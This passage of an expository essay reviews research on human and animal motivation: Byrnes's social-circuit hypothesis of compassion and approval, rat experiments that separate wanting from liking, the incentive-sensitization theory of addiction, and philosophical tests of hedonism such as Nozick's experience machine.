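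To see how this would happen, suppose a predictor of pain has three inputs, "pain", "self" and "other". Its forecast is the sum of the weights of the active inputs, and it learns from errors at a rate of 0.5, as in the spider example. Experience of your own pain has given "pain" a weight of 10 and left the others at 0. When you see a friend get hurt, "pain" and "other" are active, so the predictor forecasts 10, but your body registers no pain. The table shows what happens if the predictor keeps learning as you and your friend take turns getting hurt.

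| Event | Prediction | Pain in your body | New weight of "pain" | New weight of "self" | New weight of "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend is hurt | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| You are hurt | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Friend is hurt | 2.5 | 0 | 6.25 | 2.5 | −6.25 |
| You are hurt | 8.75 | 10 | 6.88 | 3.13 | −6.25 |
| Friend is hurt | 0.63 | 0 | 6.56 | 3.13 | −6.56 |

As the predictor learns to tell the two cases apart, its empathic response to your friend's pain falls from 10 to 2.5 and then to 0.63, while its prediction for your own pain recovers toward 10.

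If learning stops whenever you attend to your friend, the first event leaves the weights at 10, 0 and 0. Your own pain doesn't change them either, because it matches the prediction. The predictor will therefore respond to your friend's pain with 10 every time. (In practice, the sight of someone else's pain would probably activate the concept more weakly. If its activity were 0.3, the response would be 3 and just as stable.) Innate circuits can then turn each response into a real punishment, which keeps the thought of a friend's pain unpleasant.

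Byrnes agrees with Millidge that the concepts overlap, and his own hypothesis depends on that overlap. But unlike Millidge, he thinks the overlap could not motivate anyone for long unless some mechanism protected it from correction.

### Compassion, spite and approval from one circuit

Detecting that Zoe is unhappy does not settle whether you should mind. Byrnes adds an innate setting that records whether you currently regard the other person as a friend or an enemy. He also adds your own arousal on noticing them, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. A simplified version of the hypothesis is:

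reward = f × a × p

Here p is the pleasure the other person seems to feel, with displeasure counting as negative. The friend-or-enemy setting f runs from −1 to 1, and a is your arousal. If a neighbour you like (f = 0.5, a = 1) seems miserable (p = −6), the reward is −3, which is unpleasant and gives you a reason to help. If your boss is equally friendly and equally miserable but matters more to you (a = 2), the reward is −6. If an enemy (f = −0.5, a = 1) is equally miserable, the reward is +3, so the same circuit produces spite toward enemies as well as compassion toward friends.

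In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the results into four kinds of reward, depending on the friend-or-enemy setting and on whether the other person is thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to feel good about you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

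Byrnes argues that the circuit can produce a desire for approval without detecting whether anyone is thinking about you. The social attention reflex fires most strongly when people look you in the eye, talk to you or call your name, which is when they are probably thinking about you. People also learn that a louder voice, a wave or a poke will make you turn to them, so they trigger the reflex whenever they want your attention. Their pleasure is therefore most rewarding to you when they are thinking about you, and you learn to want them to think well of you. Byrnes used to treat the wish to feel liked or admired as a separate drive, but now considers it one result of this circuit.

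Rita's remark could then hurt in two ways. If you regard her as a friend and she seems displeased with you, f is positive and p is negative, so the reward is negative. If she seems to enjoy belittling you, you may begin to regard her as an enemy. Then f is negative and p is positive, so the reward is again negative. The circuit could not distinguish Rita's contempt from the misery of a bad cold, because it registers only that she feels bad. But you have separate concepts for the two, and negative valence attaches to whichever is active, so you may rehearse a clever reply to her contempt but offer her a tissue for her cold.

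Byrnes first thought that people want approval from those they like or admire, but he now thinks that whose approval matters depends on how much seems to be at stake. You may care a lot about what your boss thinks even if you like them only mildly. Some of the arousal that such people trigger may be innate, such as the reaction to a tall person who could win a fight, and some comes from learning who can affect your life. Differences in arousal could also explain why some people crave approval more than others.

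This partly explains status. Some psychologists distinguish prestige, which depends on admiration, from dominance, which depends on fear. The wish for approval would lead people to seek prestige. Byrnes suggests that a parallel circuit explains dominance by making it rewarding when someone else seems afraid or submissive. He notes that this circuit might wrongly reward you when your friend gives in to a bully who is also threatening you, though it could avoid this by switching off when you are afraid.

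Wanting approval could explain why people follow rules that their friends value, but one reader doubted that it could explain why they began punishing others for harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes. Punishing someone wins approval only if onlookers already see it as a sign that you value the rule. Byrnes replied that people could learn to see it that way from ordinary conflicts. For example, two sisters who want different dinners get angry because each makes the other's evening worse. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry at whatever they think is bad. You can then show a friend that you value honesty by getting angry at a liar. Byrnes has not worked out in detail how a quarrel would change the friend-or-enemy setting.

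Sympathy reward does not always lead people to help. If a friend's suffering makes you feel bad, you can feel better by helping, but also by thinking about something else. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people keep paying attention than why they look away. He suggests that anxiety draws their thoughts back to the friend, and that they enjoy imagining how compassionate they look to others.

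### How much of this has anyone found in the brain?

Byrnes regards the innate detectors and learned predictors in his hypothesis as "rock-solid" and feels "pretty good" about its proposals on attention and learning. But he calls its circuits for particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". His confidence in the detectors and predictors somewhat exceeds the evidence, since other researchers dispute how much of the brain learns from scratch.

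Nobody has identified cells that represent "friend" and "enemy". Byrnes expects two groups of cells that inhibit each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do, but he is reasoning by analogy. He also admits that two, three or seven circuits could do what he assigns to one. Introspection helps little, because the proposed shifts of attention last only a fraction of a second and people rarely notice such shifts.

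Byrnes suggests a way to look for the circuit. Researchers would first find one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, and trace its outgoing connections. Each group of cells these connections lead to would be a candidate for the social attention reflex, which could then be studied one by one. His best guess is that the right cells are in the hypothalamus. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which he thinks is possible within years, would help. To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would have to show that the cells not only respond to other people but also direct attention away from the body and prevent the predictors from learning.

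### Evidence from people

Other research supports the broader claim that approval and company are rewarding. For *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008), Izuma and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people. Gaining a good reputation activated the striatum, in areas that overlapped with those activated by winning money. *For Love or Money* (Saxe and Haushofer, 2008) noted that another paper in the same issue reported a similar signal for social status.

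These results show that the brain treats approval as valuable, but not that the value is innate. The striatum also responds to money, which nobody is born wanting. A person who had learned to value praise because it led to other rewards could show the same overlap.

The evidence for a basic need for company is stronger. In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova and colleagues (2020) had 40 adults spend ten hours alone, without social media, email or fiction. On another day, the same people went ten hours without food. After isolation, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier. The average craving for company was 66 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 80 for food after fasting.

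Each evening the participants looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and flowers while the researchers scanned their midbrain, which contains many dopamine neurons. The results were less clear than the paper's title suggests. In the region that the researchers had defined by anatomy, the response to social pictures was no greater after isolation than after fasting. In a region they had defined by its response to reward and novelty, it was greater after isolation than after fasting, but not significantly higher than on an ordinary day. The clearest change from an ordinary day was a weaker response to food after isolation.

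Tomova and colleagues also trained a computer program to tell from midbrain activity whether hungry people were looking at food or flowers. After isolation, the program distinguished social pictures from flowers 54.2% of the time, slightly better than chance. But it did almost as well on the ordinary day, at 53.4%, so this is weak evidence that loneliness resembles hunger. A separate experiment, *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, found that loneliness and the desire for contact increased with each hour alone, though going without food had nearly twice as large an effect on hunger.

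These findings fit the experiments in which Liu and colleagues located isolation cells in the mouse hypothalamus. But wanting company is different from wanting admiration, and Byrnes thinks loneliness has a separate circuit.

Studies of rivalry are closer to his friend-or-enemy setting. *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* describes an experiment where keen baseball fans watched plays by their favourite team, a rival and neutral teams. They enjoyed seeing the rival fail, even against a neutral team, and the rival's failures increased activity in their striatum. The striatum's response also seems to depend on closeness. According to *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, it responds more when people share winnings with a close friend than with a stranger, and least when they share with a computer.

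*Witnessing hateful people in pain modulates brain activity* reports that the striatum was more active when people watched a hateful person receive a painful injection than when they watched a likable one do so. The researchers had expected areas that process pain to respond more to the likable person, but those areas responded more to the hateful one. This counts against the idea that people feel the pain of those they like and ignore the pain of those they hate. It is easier to reconcile with Byrnes's circuit, which has to register an enemy's pain before it can make that pain rewarding. However, the researchers suspected that hateful people simply attracted more attention.

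### Rats that free their companions

In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tested whether rats would free another rat from a small enclosure whose door opened only from the outside. They ran daily sessions over 12 days. The free rats were all males of a white strain, Sprague-Dawley. Some of the trapped rats were Long-Evans, a strain with black markings. The table shows how many free rats learned to open the door.

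| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Learned to open the door |
|---|---|---|
| Had lived with the trapped rat | White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Had lived with another white rat | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Had lived with the trapped rat | Long-Evans cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Had never lived with a Long-Evans rat | Long-Evans stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Had lived with a different Long-Evans rat | Long-Evans stranger | 8 of 12 |
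| Grew up in a Long-Evans family | White stranger | 1 of 8 |
| Grew up in a Long-Evans family | Long-Evans stranger | 5 of 8 |

Two weeks with one Long-Evans rat made the white rats more willing to free strangers of that strain. White rats raised in Long-Evans families rarely helped other white rats. If an innate drive causes this behaviour, experience evidently determines which rats it applies to, much as fostering changed which animals the goats and sheep were attracted to. But the groups were small, and the fostered rats were more anxious than the others, which could have affected their behaviour. The review *In search of prosociality in rodents* counts seven studies of strain and familiarity, four of which found that these made a difference.

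The rats' reason for opening the door is also uncertain. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) found that rats opened it sooner and more often for a cagemate than when the enclosure was empty, but noted that researchers disagree about whether the rats act out of empathy or want company. Byrnes cites Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues as evidence that rats help selectively, but does not think such helping requires his circuit. Perhaps happy rats make a particular squeak that other rats find rewarding, and they help in order to hear it.

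### Could people learn to care without a social circuit?

People might also respond innately to smiles, frowns and tones of voice. That would be simpler than Byrnes's hypothesis, because the senses would supply the cue directly. Byrnes doubts that facial expressions are the main explanation, since blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. But blind people can hear whether a voice is warm or cold, so this objection does not rule out innate reactions to tone of voice.

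Another possibility is that children learn to care about others because other people control their food, comfort and safety. A reader replying to *Against empathy-by-default* suggested that, in a very social species, another's well-being may often predict one's own. A baby that smiles at its parents may be more likely to get fed. Ordinary reward learning could then make other people's happiness valuable without any extra circuit.

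Byrnes objects that people readily drop habits that stop being useful. As a child he was not allowed to drive, but he began driving without hesitation when he was old enough. If he had cared about his parents' happiness only because he depended on them, he should have stopped caring when he could support himself. This argument is stronger for people we no longer need than for spouses and colleagues, whose moods affect us throughout adulthood.

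In an experiment described by the University of Southern California's Dornsife college, people came to care more about someone whose joy had accompanied their own rewards, and they went on caring after the rewards stopped. This suggests that learned concern can last at least for a while. The result supports the learning account, but it also fits Byrnes's account. He thinks the brain may come to treat people as friends when they bring good things, such as food when you are hungry, and that their happiness would then be rewarding in itself.

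Cannell offers a more general explanation in his responses to Byrnes's essay *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. He thinks that much of human motivation comes from a drive for empowerment, which roughly means having many options in the future. This drive leads babies to learn to control their limbs. It also leads children to try to influence what their parents believe and want, because this has a huge effect on the children's lives. Cannell concludes that people learn to seek status very early and need no innate drive for it.

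Byrnes replies that a baby cannot work out what will give it more options later. Even an adult may not know whether carrying lock picks will leave them with more options, since the picks could open a locked door or get them arrested. He adds that newborn bats flap their arms and newborn humans do not, although flapping is useless to both at first. Cannell attributes most of this difference to the shape of their arms, and argues that a drive to keep options open would lead each animal to discover what its own body can do.

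Byrnes also points to evidence that genes affect how much people care about status. Cannell answers that genes could do this indirectly, for example by changing the balance between curiosity and the desire for control. He is right that heritability cannot settle whether status has its own innate drive. Byrnes's example of being secretly admired by Tom Hanks is harder for Cannell to explain, because such admiration brings the admired person no influence. A learned habit of valuing admiration could extend to this case, but Cannell would have to explain why the habit stays so strong where it is useless.

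The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that emotions such as anger and pride are learned concepts, which the brain uses to make sense of broader feelings such as pleasantness and arousal. If so, there may be no innate signal for contempt that a predictor could learn to recognise in Rita. Byrnes can accept much of this, since he also thinks that people learn their emotion concepts, and he warns that words like "anger" never match the brainstem's signals exactly. His circuit for compassion and approval needs only innate signals of pleasure, displeasure and arousal to find the learned concepts that go with them. The friend-or-enemy setting is harder to reconcile with Barrett's view, because it assumes an innate distinction between kinds of social feeling that goes beyond pleasantness and arousal.

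## Are wanting and liking the same process in the brain?

Byrnes liked his first slice of prinsesstårta, so he wanted another. People usually want what they like, but Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, argue that different brain systems produce wanting and liking. In their terms, liking is the pleasure reaction to receiving a reward, such as the taste of sugar. Wanting, which they call "incentive salience", is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on attention and behaviour.

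This is narrower than the everyday meaning of wanting. You can want a dental check-up because you know it is good for you, yet feel no pull toward the clinic. The pull can also occur without awareness. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

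Valence, as Byrnes uses the term, is closer to wanting than to liking. He thinks pleasure serves as a ground-truth signal for the predictor of valence, so liking something now affects how much you want it later.

### How researchers measure each one

Researchers measure an animal's wanting by how hard it works for a reward, how readily it approaches, and how much it eats when food is free. They measure liking mainly by its facial reactions to tastes. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. In a typical experiment, a tube delivers a solution straight into a rat's mouth, and researchers count its tongue movements, paw licks and gapes on slow-motion video. Because the rat does nothing to get the solution, its reaction does not depend on how much it wants the solution.

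The method records a rat's reaction but doesn't establish what the rat consciously feels. It also works only for tastes, so research on how much people like money or praise has to rely on what they report.

### Rats that worked for electricity

The confusion between wanting and liking goes back to a discovery in the early 1950s. James Olds sent brief electrical pulses into the brain of a rat exploring an open enclosure and noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last pulse, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats would work for such pulses. Some of Olds's rats pressed a lever as often as 5,000 times an hour and kept going for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical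 stimulation to the brain*. The effect depended on where the electrode was. In one early survey of 76 sites, rats repeatedly stimulated themselves at 36 and avoided stimulation at 11.

Olds called such sites "pleasure centers" in the title of a 1956 article. But lever pressing measures wanting, and a rat might press because each pulse renews the urge to press again. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein later tested a related idea, that stimulating the hypothalamus makes rats eat because it makes food taste better. They reported in 1988 that it did not reliably increase the rats' liking for tastes. This shows that stimulation can make an animal pursue something without making it more enjoyable, though it doesn't rule out that Olds's rats felt pleasure.

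### Liking without dopamine

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure, and Berridge and Robinson initially agreed. With Isabel Venier, they tested the idea in *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) by giving rats a toxin that destroys dopamine-releasing fibres. The rats no longer ate or drank voluntarily. If they had lost the ability to feel pleasure, sugar should no longer have made them lick their lips, but their reactions to it were normal.

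In their 2024 review, Robinson and Berridge report that this was true even of rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the upper striatum. These rats could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that does not act on dopamine could increase their liking for another taste. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine is needed neither for liking nor for learning new likes. The rats had, however, lost the motivation to get food. When researchers instead stimulated dopamine systems, rats pursued food more eagerly but did not show more liking for it.

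Evidence from people is similar. Parkinson's disease destroys many dopamine neurons, and some patients become apathetic about food and other rewards. Yet such patients give normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes.

Liking seems to depend partly on very small brain areas that Berridge and colleagues call "hedonic hotspots". *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) describes one in the nucleus accumbens with a volume of about a cubic millimetre. Injecting it with anandamide, a chemical made by the brain that acts on the same receptors as cannabis, more than doubled rats' liking reactions to sugar. Wanting depends on much larger systems, including the dopamine neurons and the areas they supply. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) describes these systems as robust and those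 for liking as fragile.

### The lever or the food tray?

Wanting can attach to different parts of the same situation. In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011), Flagel, Clark and colleagues studied two lines of rats bred for how actively they explored a new place. In each trial, a lever slid out of the wall for eight seconds, then withdrew as a food pellet dropped into a tray nearby. The rats did not have to do anything to get the pellet.

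Each group had ten rats. The active explorers learned to run to the lever and handle it, although this gained them nothing, while the others learned to go to the tray and wait. Both groups learned at the same rate, so the lever predicted food equally well for both. But in a later test, where poking their noses into a hole made only the lever appear, the active explorers worked harder.

The researchers then measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of five rats from each line. Over six sessions, the cue-approaching rats' dopamine response to the lever grew and their response to the food shrank, as expected under the standard theory of prediction errors. In the tray-approaching rats, the response to the food did not shrink, even though the rats had learned when food was coming. Eleven ordinary rats showed the same two patterns.

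In another experiment, rats received a dopamine-blocking drug before each of seven sessions. In an eighth session without the drug, the tray-approaching rats went to the tray as readily as rats that had never received it, but the cue-approaching rats had not learned to approach the lever. Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine is needed to make a cue attractive but not to learn that it predicts food.

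This conclusion may be too strong. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019) reports that blocking D1 dopamine receptors also disrupted learning to approach the tray. Blocking D2 receptors prevented rats from learning to approach the lever but not the tray. Dopamine thus seems to contribute to both kinds of learning, though approach to a cue is more sensitive to its loss.

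### A salty lever becomes attractive

How strongly a cue attracts an animal can also change before the animal has any new experience of the reward. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed this in 12 rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. When one lever appeared, together with a sound, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

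One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it and within seconds were sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. More than 80% also showed liking reactions, such as tongue movements, before they had tasted any salt in their new state. The rats were no more interested in the sugar lever than before, and almost entirely ignored the third lever.

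When the salty water arrived later that day, the rats showed 40 times as many liking reactions to it as before. The salt lever lost much of its appeal once their salt levels had returned to normal, even though they had not tasted such salty water in the meantime.

Wanting and liking changed together in this experiment, so it does not show whether they are separate processes. It does show that an animal can want something it has only ever disliked. If the lever attracted the rats only because of what had followed it before, they would have avoided it until they found out that salt now tasted good.

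Robinson and Berridge propose that the rats remembered the salty taste that the lever predicted, and that their brains judged this taste afresh according to what their bodies now needed. They describe the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which can be written as:

current pull = r + log κ + γV

Here r is the value learned earlier, κ (kappa) represents the animal's bodily state, and γV is the discounted value of whatever comes next. Suppose r is −3 and nothing of value follows, so γV is 0. In the state in which the rat learned about the lever, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the pull is −3 and the rat stays away. If salt shortage raises κ to 150, its natural logarithm is about 5 and the pull becomes about +2. Adding the logarithm matters because multiplying −3 by any positive number would leave it negative.

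However, κ cannot be a general increase in motivation, because the other levers did not become more attractive. The brain must apply the change only to the lever that stands for salt, and the formula does not explain how.

### Rats that had to taste first

Another line of research seems to show the opposite. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, even though sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets do not.

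Other rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before training pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Dickinson and Balleine call this "incentive learning". An animal has to find out how good something is in a given bodily state before that state affects how hard the animal works for it.

The effect also occurs with hunger. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. When he later tested them hungry, they worked no harder unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022), rats trained hungry also keep working when full until they have had a chance to eat the food while full.

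The result did not repeat when rats had worked for more dilute sugar water. These rats pressed the lever more as soon as they were thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine suggest that this drink tasted much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty, so they had already learned its value.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) points out that people who eat their fill of a food stop finding it pleasant and stop seeking it, apparently without having to learn anything more. But they taste the food as they become full, which is the experience that Balleine's rats lacked.

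### How can both results be right?

Robinson and Berridge think the explanation is that the brain can revalue a cue at once, but a decision to act relies on memories of how good the result was. Byrnes gives a different explanation in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). He thinks the most important factor is how soon the reward follows.

In his account, predictors of specific bodily reactions work only a few seconds ahead. The salt lever appeared just before the salty water, so the lever came to trigger a prediction of salt. The prediction stayed the same when the rats became short of salt, but the innate circuits that received it responded differently. These circuits apply a rule like "if the body lacks salt and salt is about to arrive, produce positive valence". Genes can supply such a rule in advance, which is useful because a severe lack of salt can be fatal.

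In the thirst experiment, the rats had to press the lever, walk to the drink and push open a flap. Byrnes thinks this took too long for pressing the lever to trigger a strong prediction of drinking. The valence predictor can predict further ahead, but it depends on past experience, and these rats had never drunk sugar water when thirsty. Their world-models linked the lever to sugar water, and their innate circuits could have responded to the prospect of drinking, but nothing connected the two when the rats were choosing whether to press the lever.

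Balleine's 1992 experiment supports this explanation. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever but rarely opened the flap to reach the food. Rats trained while well fed and tested while hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Opening the flap is also an action, so the difference between cues and actions does not obviously explain this result. The flap might have smelled of food and acted as a cue, but a more careful study in 1995 also found that incentive learning mattered less for actions with almost immediate results.

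Dickinson noticed something similar in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he happily set off to find more watermelon, felt nauseous only when he saw the fruit up close, and gagged when he put it in his mouth. Byrnes interprets this to mean that the idea of watermelon still had positive valence, and that the prediction of nausea appeared only when eating was imminent.

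A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague is harder to interpret. Rats that were short of salt pressed a lever more, without having tasted salt while short of it, even though they had to walk to reach their drink. But rats whose lever had given plain water pressed as much as rats whose lever had given salt water, provided both had received salt water in that cage. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made them expect salt and gave them a general urge to do something. This explanation fits his account, but it also fits the view that cues and actions work differently, because the cage is a cue.

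Research on dopamine also suggests that more than one process is involved. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) found that a dopamine-blocking drug stopped a cue from making rats work harder for food, but did not stop the rats from learning the food's new value when they tasted it while hungry.

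Byrnes is not certain of his explanation, because the rats in the salt experiment might sometimes have been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty food, which could have taught them the general rule. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified the difference between the predictors, at least for people. After gagging on watermelon, Dickinson would probably have felt queasy at the thought of it, so some predictions of bodily reactions must extend more than a few seconds ahead.

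### Addiction

Terry Robinson and Berridge applied their distinction to drug addiction in 1993. In their theory, incentive sensitisation, repeated drug use can make dopamine systems more reactive in vulnerable people, and this can last for years. Drug cues then trigger increasingly strong wanting, even though the person likes the drug no more than before. This could explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, even if they expect little pleasure.

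Some of the evidence comes from people with Parkinson's disease. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble or shop. Some patients also crave far more L-Dopa, another Parkinson's drug, than their doctors prescribe, but do not necessarily like it more than other patients do. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

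An experiment on rats separates wanting from liking more sharply. Researchers stimulated the amygdala whenever a rat came near a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two touches, but these rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The stimulation does not seem to have made the shocks pleasant, which shows that wanting can occur without liking. However, few people with addictions are likely to be in such an extreme state.

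Critics have raised several objections:

- **Withdrawal.** Some researchers, including George Koob, think that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape distress. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but point out that cocaine is addictive although its withdrawal symptoms can be mild and brief.
- **Too little dopamine.** Some brain scans of people with addictions show fewer dopamine receptors, which could mean that their reward systems respond too weakly. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may cause this loss, and that a laboratory without the usual drug cues may hide a stronger response.
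- **Habit.** Others see addiction as a habit that persists whatever its results. But people often have to find new ways to get money and drugs, which a fixed routine cannot explain.
- **Opioids.** Some researchers argue that people can become addicted to heroin and similar drugs without the dopamine systems that the theory emphasises. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, maintain that it does cover opioids, but acknowledge that this is controversial.

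The theory's creators wrote the replies, which do not rule out the other explanations. Someone may drink partly from craving, partly to relieve distress and partly out of habit. The evidence that wanting can grow without liking is stronger than the evidence that such growth is the main cause of addiction in most people.

### What can a drive attach to?

These experiments suggest that when we say "the rat wants food", its drive may be attached to a cue, an outcome or an action. We can tell these attachments apart by making the food less appealing.

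| What the drive attaches to | Example | What happens when the food loses its appeal |
|---|---|---|
| A cue | A rat approaches a lever that predicts food | It may keep approaching the lever |
| An outcome | A rat presses a lever to get food | It presses less, usually after tasting the food in its new state |
| An action | A rat has pressed a lever so often that pressing has become a habit | It keeps pressing |

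*Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) found that rats kept approaching a cue for food after the food had lost its value, but approached the food tray less. The salt experiment shows that a cue's pull can instead reverse as soon as the body's needs change. For habits, Byrnes cites a 1982 experiment in which highly practiced rats kept pressing a lever after the food had lost its value.

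Someone who walks to the bakery every Saturday may go because they want cake, out of habit, or because the window display draws them in. If the recipe gets worse, a person who wants the cake will probably stop going after a slice or two, but a person drawn by habit or the window display may keep going.

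## Do people come to value reward itself, or the things that brought it?

Suppose you walk to the bakery because you want cake. You might ultimately want the cake itself, the pleasure of eating it, or the signal that eating it produces in your brain. You usually get all three together, so we can only tell which one you want from cases where you can get some without the rest.

The signal hypothesis is that people ultimately want the brain's reward signal. The pleasure hypothesis is that they ultimately want to feel good, and want everything else as a means to that. The object hypothesis is that people learn through reward to want other things and states for their own sake, such as a friend's company or a finished novel.

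The table shows what each hypothesis predicts, assuming that the offers have no other costs or benefits.

| Offer | Signal hypothesis | Pleasure hypothesis | Object hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An implant that triggers the reward signal but feels like nothing | Accept | No interest | No interest |
| A very pleasant simulation of your ideal life | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| A payment that secures your child's future, which you will forget making | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |

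Most people have never heard of a reward signal. If goals attach to learned concepts, people cannot plan to get something they have no concept of, so most can hardly be consciously aiming for the signal. But everyone has a concept of feeling good, and it is active whenever something pleasant happens, so we would expect it to acquire value just as the concept of cake does. It is harder to tell whether pleasure is the only thing people ultimately want.

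### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English bishop, argued that it is not. He observed that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone, and thought this was because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, reconstructs the argument in two steps:

1. Some things give us pleasure only because we already wanted them.
2. Therefore, we sometimes want the things themselves and not the pleasure they bring.

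The word "some" matters, because a cool breeze can please you even if you did not want one.

In the best-known reply, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1992) argues that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only pleasure, concerns why they want it. The pleasure may come after the desire, but the expectation of pleasure can still come before it. Suppose a friend tells you that following the local football team is great fun, so you start following it and soon want the team to win. Each victory pleases you only because you wanted it, as Butler says, but you came to want it because you expected pleasure.

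Lord Kames, an 18th-century Scottish judge, tried to close this gap by arguing that you cannot expect pleasure from something until you desire it. Tilley replies that the expectation can come first, because someone you trust may recommend the thing or it may resemble things you have enjoyed.

Butler's argument undermines one common reason for believing in hedonism, which is that people usually feel pleased when they get what they wanted. If they feel pleased because they wanted the thing, their pleasure doesn't show that they wanted it for the pleasure.

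Learning adds a possibility that fits neither side's view, because past pleasure can cause a desire that doesn't aim at future pleasure. Byrnes enjoyed his first slice of prinsesstårta before he had any particular desire for it, so in his case the pleasure came first, but the desire that followed need not have been for more pleasure. Similarly, growing up in Leeds can make someone a Leeds supporter without their cheering for the sake of their childhood.

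### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a more direct test in 1974 and revised it in 1989. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem or being loved. You would not remember plugging in, and everyone else could have a machine too, so nobody would need you to stay behind. Nozick expected people to refuse.

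In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 students preferred reality to a machine that would simulate a more pleasant life. Philosophers have mainly used such refusals to argue that pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life go well. They also bear on what people want, because someone who wanted only pleasure should accept the machine.

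In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and to choose whether to leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results for three versions:

| What the students learned about their real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
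| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. Only 24 students answered each version, and he asked none of them Nozick's original question, so we cannot measure the effect of the reversal precisely. But Weijers also found signs of this attachment. He asked students to choose for a stranger who had already spent half of his life in a machine, so neither option should have been more familiar. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 55% chose the machine.

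These results weaken the claim that people refuse the machine because they value reality as such, but they give much less support to the pleasure hypothesis. Half of the students offered a fortune in Monaco turned it down, although it would presumably have been more enjoyable than student life. Fear of the unknown could explain this, but the object hypothesis also predicts it if experience has marked particular friends, places and plans as good.

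A later survey suggests that relationships are a large part of why people refuse the machine. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked 140 American adults whether permanently entering a machine offering vastly more enjoyable experiences would be the best thing for them, and 58% said no. In a version given to 101 other people, all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, so they would lose contact either way. Only 32% of this group said no.

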